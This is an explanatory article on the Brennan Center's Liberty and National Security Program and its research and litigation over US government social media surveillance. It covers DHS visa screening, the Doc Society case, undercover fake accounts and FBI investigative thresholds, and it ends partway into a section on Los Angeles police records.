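# The Brennan Center's Liberty and National Security Program on government surveillance technology

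## What the program is and how it investigates surveillance

The Liberty and National Security Program is a group of lawyers and researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University School of Law. Much of its work concerns how US federal agencies and police departments watch people: whose social media posts they read, what software they buy to do so, how long they keep what they find and who they share it with. Because the program has no power to inspect agencies, it relies on official publications and on documents it obtains through requests and lawsuits. It uses this material to argue for tighter rules.

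Relatives and former law clerks of Supreme Court Justice William J. Brennan Jr. founded the Brennan Center in 1995. The clerks raised $5 million for its endowment, according to NYU Law's 2017 profile, *A Powerhouse for Advocacy*. At the time of the profile, outside donors funded the center's entire budget, law school professors held a third of its board seats, and students worked on its projects through a clinic. It had just over 80 employees. By May 2025 it had 185 and an annual budget of $62 million, according to the program for its *2025 Brennan Legacy Awards Dinner*.

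Surveillance is a small part of the Brennan Center's work. In the year to June 2025, the Liberty and National Security Program spent $3.85 million, mostly on salaries, out of the center's total spending of $57.6 million, according to the center's *Financial Statements and Report of Independent Certified Public Accountants* (2026). The Democracy Program, which works on voting and elections, spent five times as much as the Liberty and National Security Program. Foundations pay for some of the surveillance work directly. The Packard Foundation's *William J Brennan Jr Center for Justice Inc* page lists a 2024 grant of $600,000 over three years for the Liberty and National Security Program and its work on artificial intelligence.

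The center calls itself independent and nonpartisan. InfluenceWatch's *William J. Brennan Center for Justice*, a critical profile, describes the center's priorities as "left-of-center", and its leaders' careers fit that description. Its president, Michael Waldman, ran speechwriting for President Bill Clinton. One co-chair of the board was general counsel to the Democratic National Committee, and the other was a deputy counsel to President Barack Obama. On surveillance, though, the program has opposed administrations of both parties.

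### From detention cases to data

The program began in about 2005 as a project within the center's Justice Program and first focused on presidential power after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In June 2005 it filed a brief for Jose Padilla, an American whom the military was holding without trial (Brennan Center 2005). *Twelve Steps to Restore Checks and Balances*, by Aziz Huq (2008), then the program's director, is mostly about torture, detention and secret legal opinions. It covers surveillance as part of that secrecy, listing ten unreleased Justice Department memoranda on warrantless wiretapping by the National Security Agency (NSA) and calling for their publication.

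Faiza Patel and Elizabeth Goitein are the program's senior directors, and Rachel Levinson-Waldman is its managing director. (Some older biographies, such as Lawfare's *Faiza Patel*, still call Patel co-director.) Patel came from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and has testified to the homeland security committees of both houses of Congress, according to the Brennan Center's *Faiza Patel* page. Levinson-Waldman was a civil rights lawyer at the Justice Department and then worked on academic freedom as counsel to the American Association of University Professors. The Brennan Center's *Rachel Levinson-Waldman* page lists her law review articles, which deal with police use of social media and surveillance in public places. Goitein leads the program's work on intelligence wiretapping law. In 2015 she spoke for the program when the Brennan Center and more than 30 other groups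 pressed the Obama administration to disclose how many Americans are caught up in the NSA's foreign surveillance (Brennan Center 2015).

The program's lasting concern with data took shape in *What the Government Does with Americans' Data* (Levinson-Waldman, 2013). After 2001, the government had lowered the level of suspicion officials needed to collect information about Americans, in some cases to zero. Other Brennan Center reports had already examined whether this endangered civil liberties. Levinson-Waldman asked what agencies do with the "misses", the information they collect about people who show no sign of crime or terrorism.

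She examined five kinds of collection:

- suspicious activity reports, which federal, state and local authorities send in about both criminal and non-criminal behavior
- FBI "assessments", which are investigations that require no suspicion of a crime
- national security letters, with which the FBI demands communication and financial records without going to a judge
- searches of travelers' laptops, phones and cameras at the border
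- the NSA's collection of Americans' communications

She found that agencies often handled information of no apparent investigative value exactly as they handled information that pointed to a crime. They could keep it for two weeks, five years, or 75 years or more, depending on the category. They could also share much of it with other federal agencies, local police, foreign governments and private companies.

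Levinson-Waldman quotes Gus Hunt, then the CIA's chief technology officer, at the front of her report. Hunt said the agency tries to keep all the information it gets because nobody knows what a piece of information is worth until it connects with something that arrives later. Part of her answer is that the connections officials missed before September 2001 generally led to known terrorist suspects, and more facts about ordinary people would not have supplied them.

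She also rejected the hope that software could find future terrorists by searching everyone's records for patterns. Terrorist acts, she argued, are too rare and too unlike one another to leave a pattern in everyday behavior. Rarity alone is a serious problem. In a country of 300 million, a program that wrongly flags only one innocent person in a thousand would flag 300,000 innocent people, with the few real plotters somewhere among them. She also claimed that such prediction is unlikely ever to become possible, but that is a forecast about technology and is much harder to establish.

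Her main recommendation would have reversed the post-2001 rule by barring agencies from keeping or sharing domestically gathered data about Americans for law enforcement or intelligence purposes without reasonable suspicion of a crime. Records of political or religious activity would get extra protection. She also asked for public rules on retention and sharing, regular audits, closer oversight of the National Counterterrorism Center (a federal hub that merges other agencies' data), and amendments to the Privacy Act of 1974, with an independent board to oversee it. A drawback of the suspicion rule is that agencies would have to discard the fragments Hunt wanted to save. She accepted that agencies need databases for actual investigations.

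### Working from documents

Levinson-Waldman chose her five categories in part because the rules on keeping and sharing the data were at least partly public. Most of the program's investigations also start with documents that agencies have already released.

Two kinds of document matter most at the federal level. In a privacy impact assessment, an agency describes what personal data a system collects and how it protects that data. The Privacy Act also requires an agency to publish a system of records notice when it keeps files that staff can look up by a person's name or other identifier. The notice must list the kinds of people and records in the system, the retention policy, and the "routine uses", meaning which outside bodies may receive the records and for what purpose. By comparing an old notice with its replacement, a lawyer can see that an agency has begun to collect social media identifiers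 (the usernames under which people post) or has allowed itself to share them. The program's 2019 report on social media monitoring at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) drew heavily on these documents. Contracts add the vendor's name, the price, and sometimes a description of what the software does, which the notices often leave out.

The program files records requests when public documents do not contain the information it needs. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency, and similar state and city laws cover police departments. A federal agency normally has 20 working days to decide on a request, and it may withhold material under nine exemptions, including ones for classified information and police techniques. If the agency refuses or does not answer, the requester can sue, and the agency must then justify to a judge what it is withholding.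 The program has sued for records on police use of fake social media accounts and on the New York police's predictive policing software.

Lawsuits are expensive for a group of this size, and outside law firms do some of the legal work for free. The Brennan Center thanked twenty of them in its 2025 dinner program. In its accounts, the center valued the legal work donated to the Liberty and National Security Program at about $107,000 in the year to June 2025, down from about $451,000 the year before.

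The program then publishes what it has obtained, usually with an analysis, so that reporters, other lawyers and legislators can check the originals. Staff then advocate by testifying to legislatures and commenting on proposed rules and policy reviews. The Brennan Center's *Big Data Request for Information* (2014), a letter to the White House science office, is an early example. Staff also draft bills. According to Lawfare, Patel developed the legislation for an independent inspector general over the New York police.

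Investigating surveillance through public notices, records requests and lawsuits has limits. Agencies redact the records they release, and may remove a tool's name or capabilities. Requests and lawsuits can take years, and the agency may have replaced the system by then. This method also tends to miss programs whose rules are entirely secret, because there is no public notice to read and nothing specific to request.

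A deeper difficulty is that most of these papers describe what officials may do rather than what they do. In 2013 a customs officer could copy the entire contents of a citizen's laptop without any suspicion, but the rule doesn't show how many laptops officers copied. Even reports that Congress requires can miss most of an activity. A 2007 law makes agencies report their data mining, but, as Levinson-Waldman pointed out, it defines data mining as a search for predictive patterns. Agencies therefore need not report a search that starts with a person's name.

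The program also has a settled view of monitoring when it reads the documents. The Brennan Center's *Social Media* (2019) page states that monitoring "curtails free speech and undermines privacy" and that there is little evidence that it works. The second claim relies on the gap in the records. If agencies have published no measure of success, the public has no evidence of success. That is a good reason to demand the figures, but it doesn't prove that the monitoring fails.

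### Why public posts have little constitutional protection

The Fourth Amendment forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures". Since the 1960s the Supreme Court has mostly asked whether officials intruded on a reasonable expectation of privacy, and it has held that people have none in what they knowingly expose to the public. An officer who reads a public post is therefore not conducting a search under the amendment, and needs neither a warrant nor a reason. Courts have generally taken the same view when a user accepts a friend request from an officer using a false name. In the 1970s the Court added the third-party doctrine, under which a person who voluntarily gives information to a company, such as a bank or a telephone company, usually loses Fourth Amendment protection for it.

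*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) was the first major limit on that doctrine for digital records. Police had obtained records from wireless carriers that showed where a robbery suspect's phone had been. The Court held that taking as little as seven days of such records was a search, because of how much they reveal and how constantly people carry phones, as a law firm's client alert, *Every Phone Leaves a Trail* (2026), explains. The justices wrote that people keep some Fourth Amendment protection even in public, in a passage that Root quotes in *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case* (2026). The ruling draws on the idea of aggregation, which is that anyone on the street can see a person walk into a clinic, but a complete log of that person's movements exposes friendships, faith and health. Levinson-Waldman's 2013 report opens with Justice Sonia Sotomayor's statement of the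 same idea.

On June 29, 2026, the Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*. The case concerned a geofence warrant, which requires a company to give police data on phones that were near a crime scene. Prosecutors argued that the defendant had no expectation of privacy because he had opted in to Google's location history. The Court disagreed, six to three, and held that obtaining even a few hours of location data is a search, as NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) describes. It sent the question of whether this search was lawful back to a lower court, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

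Both rulings help the program's argument but don't settle it. A court could extend their reasoning to social media, since ten years of someone's posts, sorted by software, may reveal as much as a week of location data. But both cases were about records that a phone produces while its owner goes about the day, whereas people choose to publish their public posts.

The program relies heavily on the First Amendment, which protects speech, religion and association, including much anonymous speech. It argues that surveillance has a chilling effect, meaning that people tend to say less or avoid lawful activity because they believe they are watched. Even people who post publicly may stop when they learn that an immigration officer will read their posts. This argument can be difficult to bring in court because a plaintiff needs standing, which means showing an injury that the defendant caused and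 that a court order would likely remedy. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), a challenge to the Army's surveillance of civilian political activity, the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff's own sense of being chilled was not enough.

The program's early evidence was mostly historical. Levinson-Waldman quoted the Church Committee, the Senate inquiry that warned in 1976 that massive central files threaten to "chill" free expression. She recounted its findings that the FBI had disrupted civil rights and antiwar groups and had supplied names to an Internal Revenue Service unit that President Richard Nixon used against his opponents. This history is strong evidence that officials misuse files, but weaker evidence of how many people keep quiet for fear of them.

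Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, tracked visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, which he picked with a keyword list that DHS analysts had used to monitor social media. Visits dropped after the revelations about NSA surveillance in June 2013, and the longer-term trend also turned downward. In a survey of American writers that the association PEN published the same year, 28 percent said they had curtailed or avoided activity on social media because of surveillance. Wikipedia traffic records what people did, but it measures only reading, and other events may have affected it. The writers described their own behavior, and those who worry most about surveillance may have been most likely to answer. Together, the findings make the chilling effect hard to dismiss, though neither study looked at people whose visa or right to stay in the country depended on how an officer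 interpreted their posts.

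## Screening travelers and visa applicants by their social media

In December 2016, DHS began asking some foreign travelers for their social media usernames. The question was optional and went only to people from 38 mainly Western European countries whose citizens can visit without a visa. By the end of May 2019, the State Department was requiring usernames from nearly all visa applicants, about 15 million people a year.

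That month, Patel, Levinson-Waldman and colleagues (2019) described in *Social Media Monitoring* what DHS did with this kind of information. They used staff handbooks and press reports as well as the program's usual public notices, contracts and FOIA files. One of them wrote in *How ICE and Other DHS Agencies Mine Social Media* (Common Dreams, 2019) that they had reviewed more than 150 government documents.

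The report covers the four DHS agencies most involved in immigration. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) checked the social media accounts of people applying to visit and searched travelers' phones. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) used CBP's data to prescreen air passengers. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used social media to find visitors who had overstayed or broken the terms of their visas. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) vetted refugees and people applying for benefits such as citizenship.

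These files also included Americans, because an officer who reads a foreign applicant's page sees posts by American friends and relatives. The number of travelers whose phones or other devices CBP searched at the border was also growing, from 8,503 in fiscal year 2015 to 30,200 in 2017. About a fifth of the searches involved Americans, according to an ABC News figure that the report cites.

Officers often looked for "national security" concerns, which no public document defined. Patel and colleagues feared that officers would treat unpopular politics or Muslim belief as a danger. At least two of DHS's early screening trials had singled out Syrian refugees. In January 2019, CBP staff in San Diego compiled a list of 59 people with apparent links to migrant caravans, 40 of them US citizens. The list included photographs, several of them taken from social media profiles. Although it came from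 border enforcement rather than visa screening, the list made the fear of political targeting harder to dismiss.

The report accepted that some of the monitoring might be justified. In the Brennan Center's press release, *Government Expands Social Media Surveillance with Little Evidence of Effectiveness* (2019), Levinson-Waldman asked Congress to oversee the programs and make DHS disclose enough for the public to judge them.

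### From a form to a file

Suppose a French engineer applied to visit New York in 2019 and typed her Twitter handle into the optional box on the Visa Waiver Program's online form. CBP checked her details against security and law enforcement databases. If the check turned up "possible information of concern", or something that needed confirming, an officer could use the handle to find her account. Officers could have looked for her accounts even if she had left the box blank.

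The officer could read her posts and what other people had written on her page. CBP presumed that at least some of this was accurate, reasoning that people have some control over what appears there. Officers could also trace her friends and followers, and then those people's contacts, to look for anyone who might pose a risk. They were supposed to read only public material through official accounts, but they could get around that through masked monitoring, in which officers hide their government affiliation.

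CBP's policy was not to refuse entry solely because of social media. Patel and colleagues thought this offered weak protection, since an officer could cite a questionable post along with almost any other concern. The engineer would also have had no chance to explain what she meant, and officers do misread posts. In 2012, officers at a Los Angeles airport turned away a British visitor who had tweeted that he was going to "destroy America", slang for partying.

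A visa waiver applicant's social media handle went into the Automated Targeting System, the CBP database that also generates risk scores for travelers. Visa waiver applications were supposed to be deleted after three years, but the Automated Targeting System kept most information for 15 years by default, and DHS admitted that it did not "consistently follow source system retention periods". Since 2015, DHS had also been copying the system's contents in bulk into a department-wide database, so both databases could still hold a handle after the application was deleted. CBP also shared visa waiver information with the Justice and State Departments.

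USCIS keeps an Alien File, the official record of a person's immigration history, on people who settle in the United States. These files may include social media information, and USCIS stores them until 100 years after the person's birth, so officials could read old posts decades after they were written.

The retention finding is among the report's best supported because it rests on DHS's own admission. It is much less clear how often officers opened travelers' accounts. In a 2017 audit of the visa waiver system, even DHS's Privacy Office could not verify that CBP was collecting only the personal information its officers needed.

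### Whether the screening works

Pressure to vet applicants' accounts grew after December 2015, when a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Investigators linked a pro-Islamic State Facebook account to one of the attackers, Tashfeen Malik, who had come to the country on a visa. The Week's *U.S. immigration officials were reportedly barred from vetting visa applicants' social media* relays a former DHS official's account of a secret policy against reviewing applicants' posts, which the homeland security secretary declined to end in early 2014. Many people saw this as an obvious gap. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Should Tread Carefully on Social Media Vetting* urged caution, but the conservative think tank agreed that screening seemed an attractive way to find terrorists when the Islamic State was recruiting on the same platforms.

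The Department of Homeland Security (2021) wanted social media handles to help with routine identity verification as well as to screen for security threats. An officer deciding on a visa has a form and usually a short interview, and years of public posts could confirm or contradict what the applicant says about a job or a marriage. Government lawyers have also argued that officials often can't tell whether someone needs closer scrutiny until they check that person's social media.

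DHS tested the idea in 2016, when ICE ran one pilot program and USCIS ran five. At the end of that year, DHS summarized the USCIS results in a brief for the incoming Trump administration, which Patel and colleagues quote at length. USCIS had screened 12,000 refugee applicants and 1,500 people applying for immigration benefits. Social media information helped in "a small number of cases", mainly by suggesting further lines of inquiry. Staff could not reliably match accounts to applicants. When they did find the right account, they had trouble judging whether its contents were authentic, what they meant in context, and whether they pointed to fraud or danger. DHS also warned that mass screening took staff away from the targeted vetting they were trained to do.

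None of the 1,500 benefit applicants was refused "solely or primarily" because of social media. USCIS rules already prohibited refusing anyone solely on public-source information, so part of this result was guaranteed. The refugee programs provide stronger evidence that the screening was ineffective. In three of the four programs, the accounts showed no clear link to a national security concern, even for applicants whom other checks had flagged as possible threats, although some of those applicants may have been harmless.

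In February 2017, DHS's inspector general audited the pilots and found that the department had not measured whether they worked. A Brennan Center author, writing in Government Executive, quotes the audit's finding that the programs lacked "criteria for measuring performance". Without such measurement, the pilots are a poor basis for a larger program, as Patel and colleagues concluded, but they are equally poor proof that screening fails. In the press release, Patel said there was "no evidence" that the programs helped identify risk. The brief supports the slightly weaker claim that they helped rarely and only a little.

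The pilots were also too small to show whether screening would catch a deadly terrorist. The same Government Executive article cites a calculation by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that between 2002 and 2016 one such person got in for every 379 million decisions to admit a foreigner. A trial with 13,500 people would almost certainly include none. No pilot could count the people who never applied because they expected a check, either.

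The results are ten years old. Since 2019, visa applicants have had to supply their social media handles, which solves much of the matching problem for those who answer honestly, and software for reading text is much better. These changes are a good reason to run the test again with proper measures of success, though we can't predict the result from them.

A later official judgment concerned DHS's evidence, not the screening itself. In July 2020, the department asked the White House Office of Management and Budget for permission to collect social media handles on its travel and immigration forms. The plan would have covered an estimated 30 million applicants a year, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Promising First Step Towards Curtailing Social Media Surveillance*. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP and USCIS Collect Individuals’ Social Media Information*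 lists forms for visa waivers, asylum, green cards and citizenship among those included.

The Paperwork Reduction Act requires an agency that wants to collect information from the public to show that the information will be useful. On April 2, the Office of Management and Budget (2021) rejected DHS's proposal to collect social media handles, partly because DHS still had not "adequately demonstrated the practical utility" of the handles four years after the inspector general's audit. It also noted that President Biden had rescinded the order behind the plan. The Brennan Center's *White House Office Rejects DHS Proposal to Collect Social Media Data* (2021) urged the administration to drop the State Department's visa rule too.

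### Doc Society v. Rubio

The program was already challenging that rule in court. The rule requires applicants to list every handle they have used in the past five years on any of 20 platforms, including pseudonyms. When the State Department proposed it in 2018, roughly 10,000 comments raised concerns about free speech, privacy and effectiveness. The department replied that it would look only at what people had shared publicly, but acknowledged that the rule would remove the anonymity some platforms offer.

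On December 5, 2019, the Brennan Center joined the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech group at Columbia University, and the law firm Simpson Thacher & Bartlett in filing a lawsuit. They represented Doc Society and the International Documentary Association, two American organizations that support documentary filmmakers around the world, according to the Knight Institute's *Doc Society v. Rubio* page. Some of the filmmakers these organizations work with post under pseudonyms to protect themselves from their own governments. The State Department could keep their handles indefinitely and, in some circumstances, share them with foreign governments.

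The organizations claimed that the rule violated the First Amendment by discouraging speech and association. They also cited the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts strike down agency actions that are arbitrary or exceed the agency's powers. One association member living in the Midwest had gone through three years of posts and deleted criticism of the administration. Others had decided not to apply for visas, so the organizations lost online contacts and guests at their events.

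On his first day in office, Biden revoked the 2017 order that had led to the rule, and the court paused the case while his administration reviewed the policy. The administration then told the court it did not expect to rescind the rule. In a statement from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Patel pointed out that OMB had rejected a "practically identical" DHS proposal the year before. The contrast is awkward for the government, though OMB had already approved the State Department's forms under Trump.

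In August 2023, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed *Doc Society v. Blinken*. The judge reasoned that foreigners applying from abroad have no First Amendment rights, and that Americans have no general right to hear more from unnamed people overseas. But he accepted the organizations' argument that some noncitizens living in the United States were censoring themselves because they would one day need a new visa, and that this burdened their constitutional rights.

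Normally the government would then have had to justify the burden, and the judge wrote that he would likely have let the case continue. But because courts defer to Congress and the president on who may enter the country, he asked only whether the rule had a conceivable rational basis, which did not require evidence that it worked. He found that it had one because social media accounts contain so much personal information that could help confirm an identity or check an application. He dismissed the Administrative Procedure Act claim for a similar reason. Immigration law lets the State Department ask for information "necessary" to enforce it, but the judge would have had to second-guess officials on enforcement to decide what was necessary.

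This reasoning made the program's best factual point almost useless in court. DHS had failed to meet its burden of showing OMB that collecting handles was useful, but in court the film organizations had to rule out every conceivable justification for collecting them.

The appeals court decided the case on other grounds. In *Doc Society v. Marco Rubio*, Judge Childs (2025) wrote for a three-judge panel on June 27, 2025, that the organizations lacked standing because they had not shown that winning would help them. Even without the rule, a consular officer could ask an individual applicant for social media handles at an interview. Filmmakers might stay just as quiet knowing that an officer might ask as they did when the question was always on the form. "Or they may not," she wrote, but the complaint contained no specific claims either way.

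Some people would probably post more freely if they were no longer almost certain to have to disclose their accounts. The district judge had drawn that inference, but the appeals court wanted the organizations to spell it out, perhaps with statements from members about what they would do. The government's power to ask some applicants for their accounts therefore made it harder to challenge a rule requiring nearly all applicants to disclose them.

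The panel limited its decision to "this complaint" and sent the case back so the lower court could consider, among other things, whether the organizations could amend the complaint. It also vacated the rest of the 2023 order, so neither decision settles whether the rule is constitutional. The Knight Institute now lists the lawsuit as concluded, after more than five years of litigation that left the rule in place.

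### Watching people already in the country

By then the government had turned to foreigners who already had visas. In March 2025, Axios reported that the State Department was starting a program called "Catch and Revoke". It would use artificial intelligence to review student visa holders' social media accounts and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas or other groups that the United States lists as terrorist organizations. Patel argued in the online journal Just Security that month that the program threatened First Amendment rights, and that software was poor at identifying which posts support terrorism. More accurate software would not resolve the First Amendment problem if officials treat lawful criticism of a war as support for terrorism, because it would find more of the critics.

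DHS also returned to the forms that OMB had rejected. In 2022, CBP had tried to make the visa waiver question mandatory for roughly 15 million applicants a year. The Brennan Center and the Electronic Privacy Information Center objected that CBP still had no evidence that the question was useful. USCIS's *Agency Information Collection Activities; New Collection* (September 2025) announced a plan to collect social media handles on immigration forms. Commenters again said that the plan lacked practical utility. DHS replied by describing its internal safeguards, which require a privacy office to approve each use of social media and staff to take training and sign rules of behavior.

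The Brennan Center (2025) and the Knight Institute called the USCIS plan a repeat of the rejected plan, with even less explanation. In February 2026, the Brennan Center (2026) and its allies made the same complaint about a new CBP proposal for visa waiver travelers. Their demand is modest, since OMB said in 2021 that any similar proposal must show benefits greater than its "monetary and social" costs. DHS could meet this demand if it has kept records of what screening has found since 2016.

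Three labor unions, not the program, brought the largest court challenge to this newer monitoring. The United Auto Workers, the Communications Workers of America and the American Federation of Teachers sued the State Department and DHS in New York on October 16, 2025. Their lawyers include the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The unions said surveillance had chilled the online speech of thousands of their members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Unions Sue Over Trump Targeting Visa Holders’ Online Speech* (2025). Their *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that officials use automated tools to find noncitizens lawfully in the country who express views the government dislikes, then threaten them with immigration enforcement to silence them.

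In the *Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York again argued that the unions lacked standing, because they had not identified any member whom officials were actually watching and the mere existence of a program is not an injury under *Laird v. Tatum*. The government said that one member worried about a citizenship application had made an account private and deleted another, which was the opposite of complying with a demand for public profiles. It said that another had avoided applying for immigration benefits because of the handle requirement, but had not said that they planned to apply before the requirement existed. The government also argued that immigration law sends such disputes to the courts that review deportation orders.

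On October 1, 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein rejected these arguments. He held that the unions had standing for themselves and their members, and that his court could hear the case, according to the docket on the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America* page. EFF's *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration’s Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward* (2026) called it the unions' first major win in the case. The unions are in a better position than the filmmakers were because their suit concerns noncitizens living in the United States, whose speech the First Amendment protects. They still have to prove that the surveillance works as they allege, and Hellerstein has not yet decided whether it is unconstitutional.

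## Federal agents and police watching people online

Visa applicants know that an officer may read their posts, but people inside the United States usually cannot tell whether one is reading theirs. The officer may also be using a false name.

### Fake accounts at Homeland Security

A DHS agency that wants to use social media in its work first sends a form to the department's privacy office for approval. ICE listed these forms in a January 2017 request to the National Archives about how long to keep its records. The Brennan Center cited that list when it asked DHS for the department's social media files in 2018, and it sued in 2020. The center's *Documents Reveal Widespread Use of Fake Social Media Accounts by DHS* (2023) analyzes the more than 3,000 pages of guidance and emails that DHS handed over.

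The pages included 35 of the approval forms. Fourteen let officers hide that they worked for DHS, and 12 of those expressly allowed fake accounts, according to The Record's *Probe reveals DHS relies on fake social media accounts to investigate targets*. Redactions may conceal others. The forms don't show how many fake accounts officers ran.

On one form, ICE explained that its undercover agents often need to "appear to be engaged in a criminal enterprise" and befriend the people they are investigating. That reasoning justifies infiltrating a smuggling ring better than it justifies the University of Farmington, a school that ICE invented. From 2017 to 2019, agents gave the school an online presence, with fake staff profiles, to draw prospective students into visa fraud. The operation led to more than 170 arrests, according to EFF.

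Facebook requires people to use their real names and makes no exception for the police. In 2018 it asked the Memphis police to stop impersonating people on the platform, after a lawsuit revealed that officers had used fake profiles to read activists' private posts. But the rule is only company policy, and Facebook enforces it mainly by closing accounts. In response to the center's findings, DHS said it was committed to privacy and civil liberties, and that its tools supported investigations of terrorism, trafficking and threats to infrastructure.

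DHS rules used to distinguish between monitoring people online and interacting with them. Under masked monitoring, an officer with an alias could read public posts but couldn't send a friend request or ask to enter a private group. Undercover engagement allowed far more and needed stricter approval. In February 2026, the journalist Ken Klippenstein reported in *ICE Masks Up in More Ways Than One* on a leaked CBP plan that adds a level between the two. Under "masked engagement", officers with aliases may befriend or follow people and join groups, but may not enter into "substantive engagement", a term the rules leave vague.

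The plan gives the purpose as "accessing Publicly Available Information", though posts that a user has restricted to friends are not public. An officer in a closed group can read everything its members post there without writing anything. Levinson-Waldman told Klippenstein that CBP appears to think friending someone is less invasive than talking to them. She called the policy "insidious" because it could still expose a person's social network and preferences.

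A senior DHS official told Klippenstein that more than 6,500 agents and intelligence staff could use masked engagement. Other sources said officers had already used it to enter pro-Palestinian groups. Both claims come from anonymous sources, but the rule itself is in the leaked plan. A DHS spokesperson replied that the department had used undercover powers for years to catch child molesters, but did not say when masked engagement began or what limits it had.

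DHS also buys monitoring software. In December 2021, the program asked for records about three vendors, ShadowDragon, Voyager Labs and Logically. In that request, the Brennan Center (2022) cited three ICE contracts for ShadowDragon products. It sued in federal court in New York in 2022, arguing that the public urgently needed to know what DHS had bought and how the department used it. Klippenstein lists ShadowDragon among the tools DHS was still using in 2026.

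The program criticizes DHS most sharply over its Office of Intelligence and Analysis, which shares what it gathers with police across the country. In 2022 comments to a federal privacy board, the Brennan Center cited an inspector general's finding that the office had published 366 reports in response to the 2020 racial justice protests. The office published none between that year's election and the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol. The center questioned the office's objectivity, though the office may just have become cautious after being criticized for overreach.

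In August 2021, the Brennan Center and other groups asked DHS to abandon a plan to search social media for "narratives" that might incite violence. They agreed that far-right violence needed a strong response, but warned that millions of people held such views and almost none would commit a violent crime. Officials have since monitored discussion of other causes too. IBTimes UK reported that a leaked Border Patrol bulletin from January 2026 shows intelligence staff tracking Reddit users who discussed protests, and recommending that the tracking continue even where they had recorded no evidence of planned violence.

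### What the FBI may do before it has evidence

People had planned much of the January 6 attack openly on social media. When Senator Kyrsten Sinema asked in 2021 whether the FBI monitored such conversations, Jill Sanborn, the FBI's assistant director for counterterrorism, said it did not. "It's not within our authorities," she replied (The Intercept, 2023).

The FBI's own rules contradict her. German and Mueller-Hsia (2022), in *Focusing the FBI*, a report for the Brennan Center, trace the change to guidelines that Attorney General Michael Mukasey issued in 2008 and to a 2011 revision of the FBI's manual. Agents now work at four levels:

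| Level | What an agent needs | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-assessment | No open inquiry and no written purpose | Search public posts and commercial databases |
| Assessment | An authorized purpose, such as preventing crime, but no facts suggesting wrongdoing | Save public posts and send informants to befriend people online |
| Preliminary investigation | "Information or an allegation", which may be speculative | Run undercover operations |
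| Full investigation | Facts that reasonably indicate a crime or security threat | Use any lawful method, including wiretaps with a court's approval |

An agent can open an assessment for 30 days without a supervisor's approval, and supervisors can renew it indefinitely. Agents need little to open even the third level of investigation. In 2010, the Justice Department's inspector general found that agents had investigated advocacy groups after making the required allegations themselves, by speculating that the groups might commit crimes in the future. A preliminary investigation related to terrorism also puts its subject on the terrorist watch list.

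The FBI's rules on false identities online are stricter than CBP's new plan. Just Security's *Guardrails Needed for FBI Access to Social Media Monitoring* explains that agents can't use a false identity to connect with people online during an assessment. They can send an informant instead, which weakens the protection considerably.

The rules also forbid investigations based "solely" on speech or other activity protected by the First Amendment. The program considers this a weak limit because an agent can always cite, as a further reason, the possibility that a protest might turn violent. The FBI has complied poorly with the requirement for extra approvals in sensitive cases, such as those involving political groups or journalists. When it audited 353 of these cases in 2019, it found 747 errors.

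German (a former FBI agent) and Mueller-Hsia argue that broad powers make the bureau worse at its job by burying real threats in false alarms. They point out that the FBI had received social media threats about the Capitol before January 6. This shows that agents didn't lack access, but it is weaker evidence that they had too much to read, since officials can also fail to act on a warning they understood.

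After the attack, the FBI put another $27 million into monitoring software. One contract covered 5,000 licenses for Babel X, a keyword search tool also advertised as offering "predictive analytics", according to CPO Magazine's *FBI Investing Heavily in Social Media Tracking*. The bureau also gave ZeroFox a $14 million contract for social media alerts, replacing Dataminr. FBI staff run their own searches in Babel X, but ZeroFox runs searches for them using terms they supply, as Biometric Update reported from a federal privacy board's findings.

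German and Mueller-Hsia asked Congress and the attorney general to restore the rule that agents need facts suggesting a crime before they investigate. Attorney General Edward Levi had introduced such a rule in 1976 in response to the Church Committee. Agents could still act on a public post containing a credible threat, but they would have to leave ambiguous posts alone, including a few meant as real threats.

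The low threshold became more important on September 25, 2025, when President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7) on domestic terrorism and political violence. It lists "anti-Christian", "anti-capitalism" and "anti-American" views as possible signs that someone will commit terrorism, according to the Brooklyn Eagle, and tells FBI-led task forces to disrupt groups before they act. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Orders Targeting Antifascism Aim to Criminalize Opposition* (2025) calls the threat in the memo "an imagined left-wing conspiracy". Patel told Salon (2025) that the memo put protest "in the crosshairs" along with actual crime.

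An agent needs only an authorized purpose, not a new crime, to open an assessment. The memo supplies that purpose and a list of beliefs to look for, even though a president can't create a crime by memo and US law has no procedure for designating domestic groups as terrorist organizations. A White House spokesperson told NOTUS that the president's actions would end illegal activity by a "vast network inciting violence" (*Trump's Directive on 'Organized Political Violence' Could Lead to Increased Surveillance*). The FBI has long answered such criticism by saying that it investigates violence, not protected speech, as Defending Rights & Dissent's *Can the FBI Spy on the First Amendment?* (2026) notes. A good test of that answer would be to count the assessments opened since the memo by the reason given for each.

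Local officers who join the task forces work under the attorney general's guidelines, which are often looser than their own departments' rules.

### Los Angeles: street stops and sales pitches

In a 2016 survey of 539 police departments, 70 percent said they used social media to gather intelligence and monitor public sentiment. To learn how police did this, the Brennan Center (2020) requested records from departments in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and Baltimore in January 2020, and it added Washington, DC, that December. Baltimore's police had stopped using monitoring software.

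The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) sent the Brennan Center three documents and closed the center's records request. After the center sued, the department released more than 10,000 pages, which the center's *LAPD Social Media Monitoring Documents* (2021) describes.

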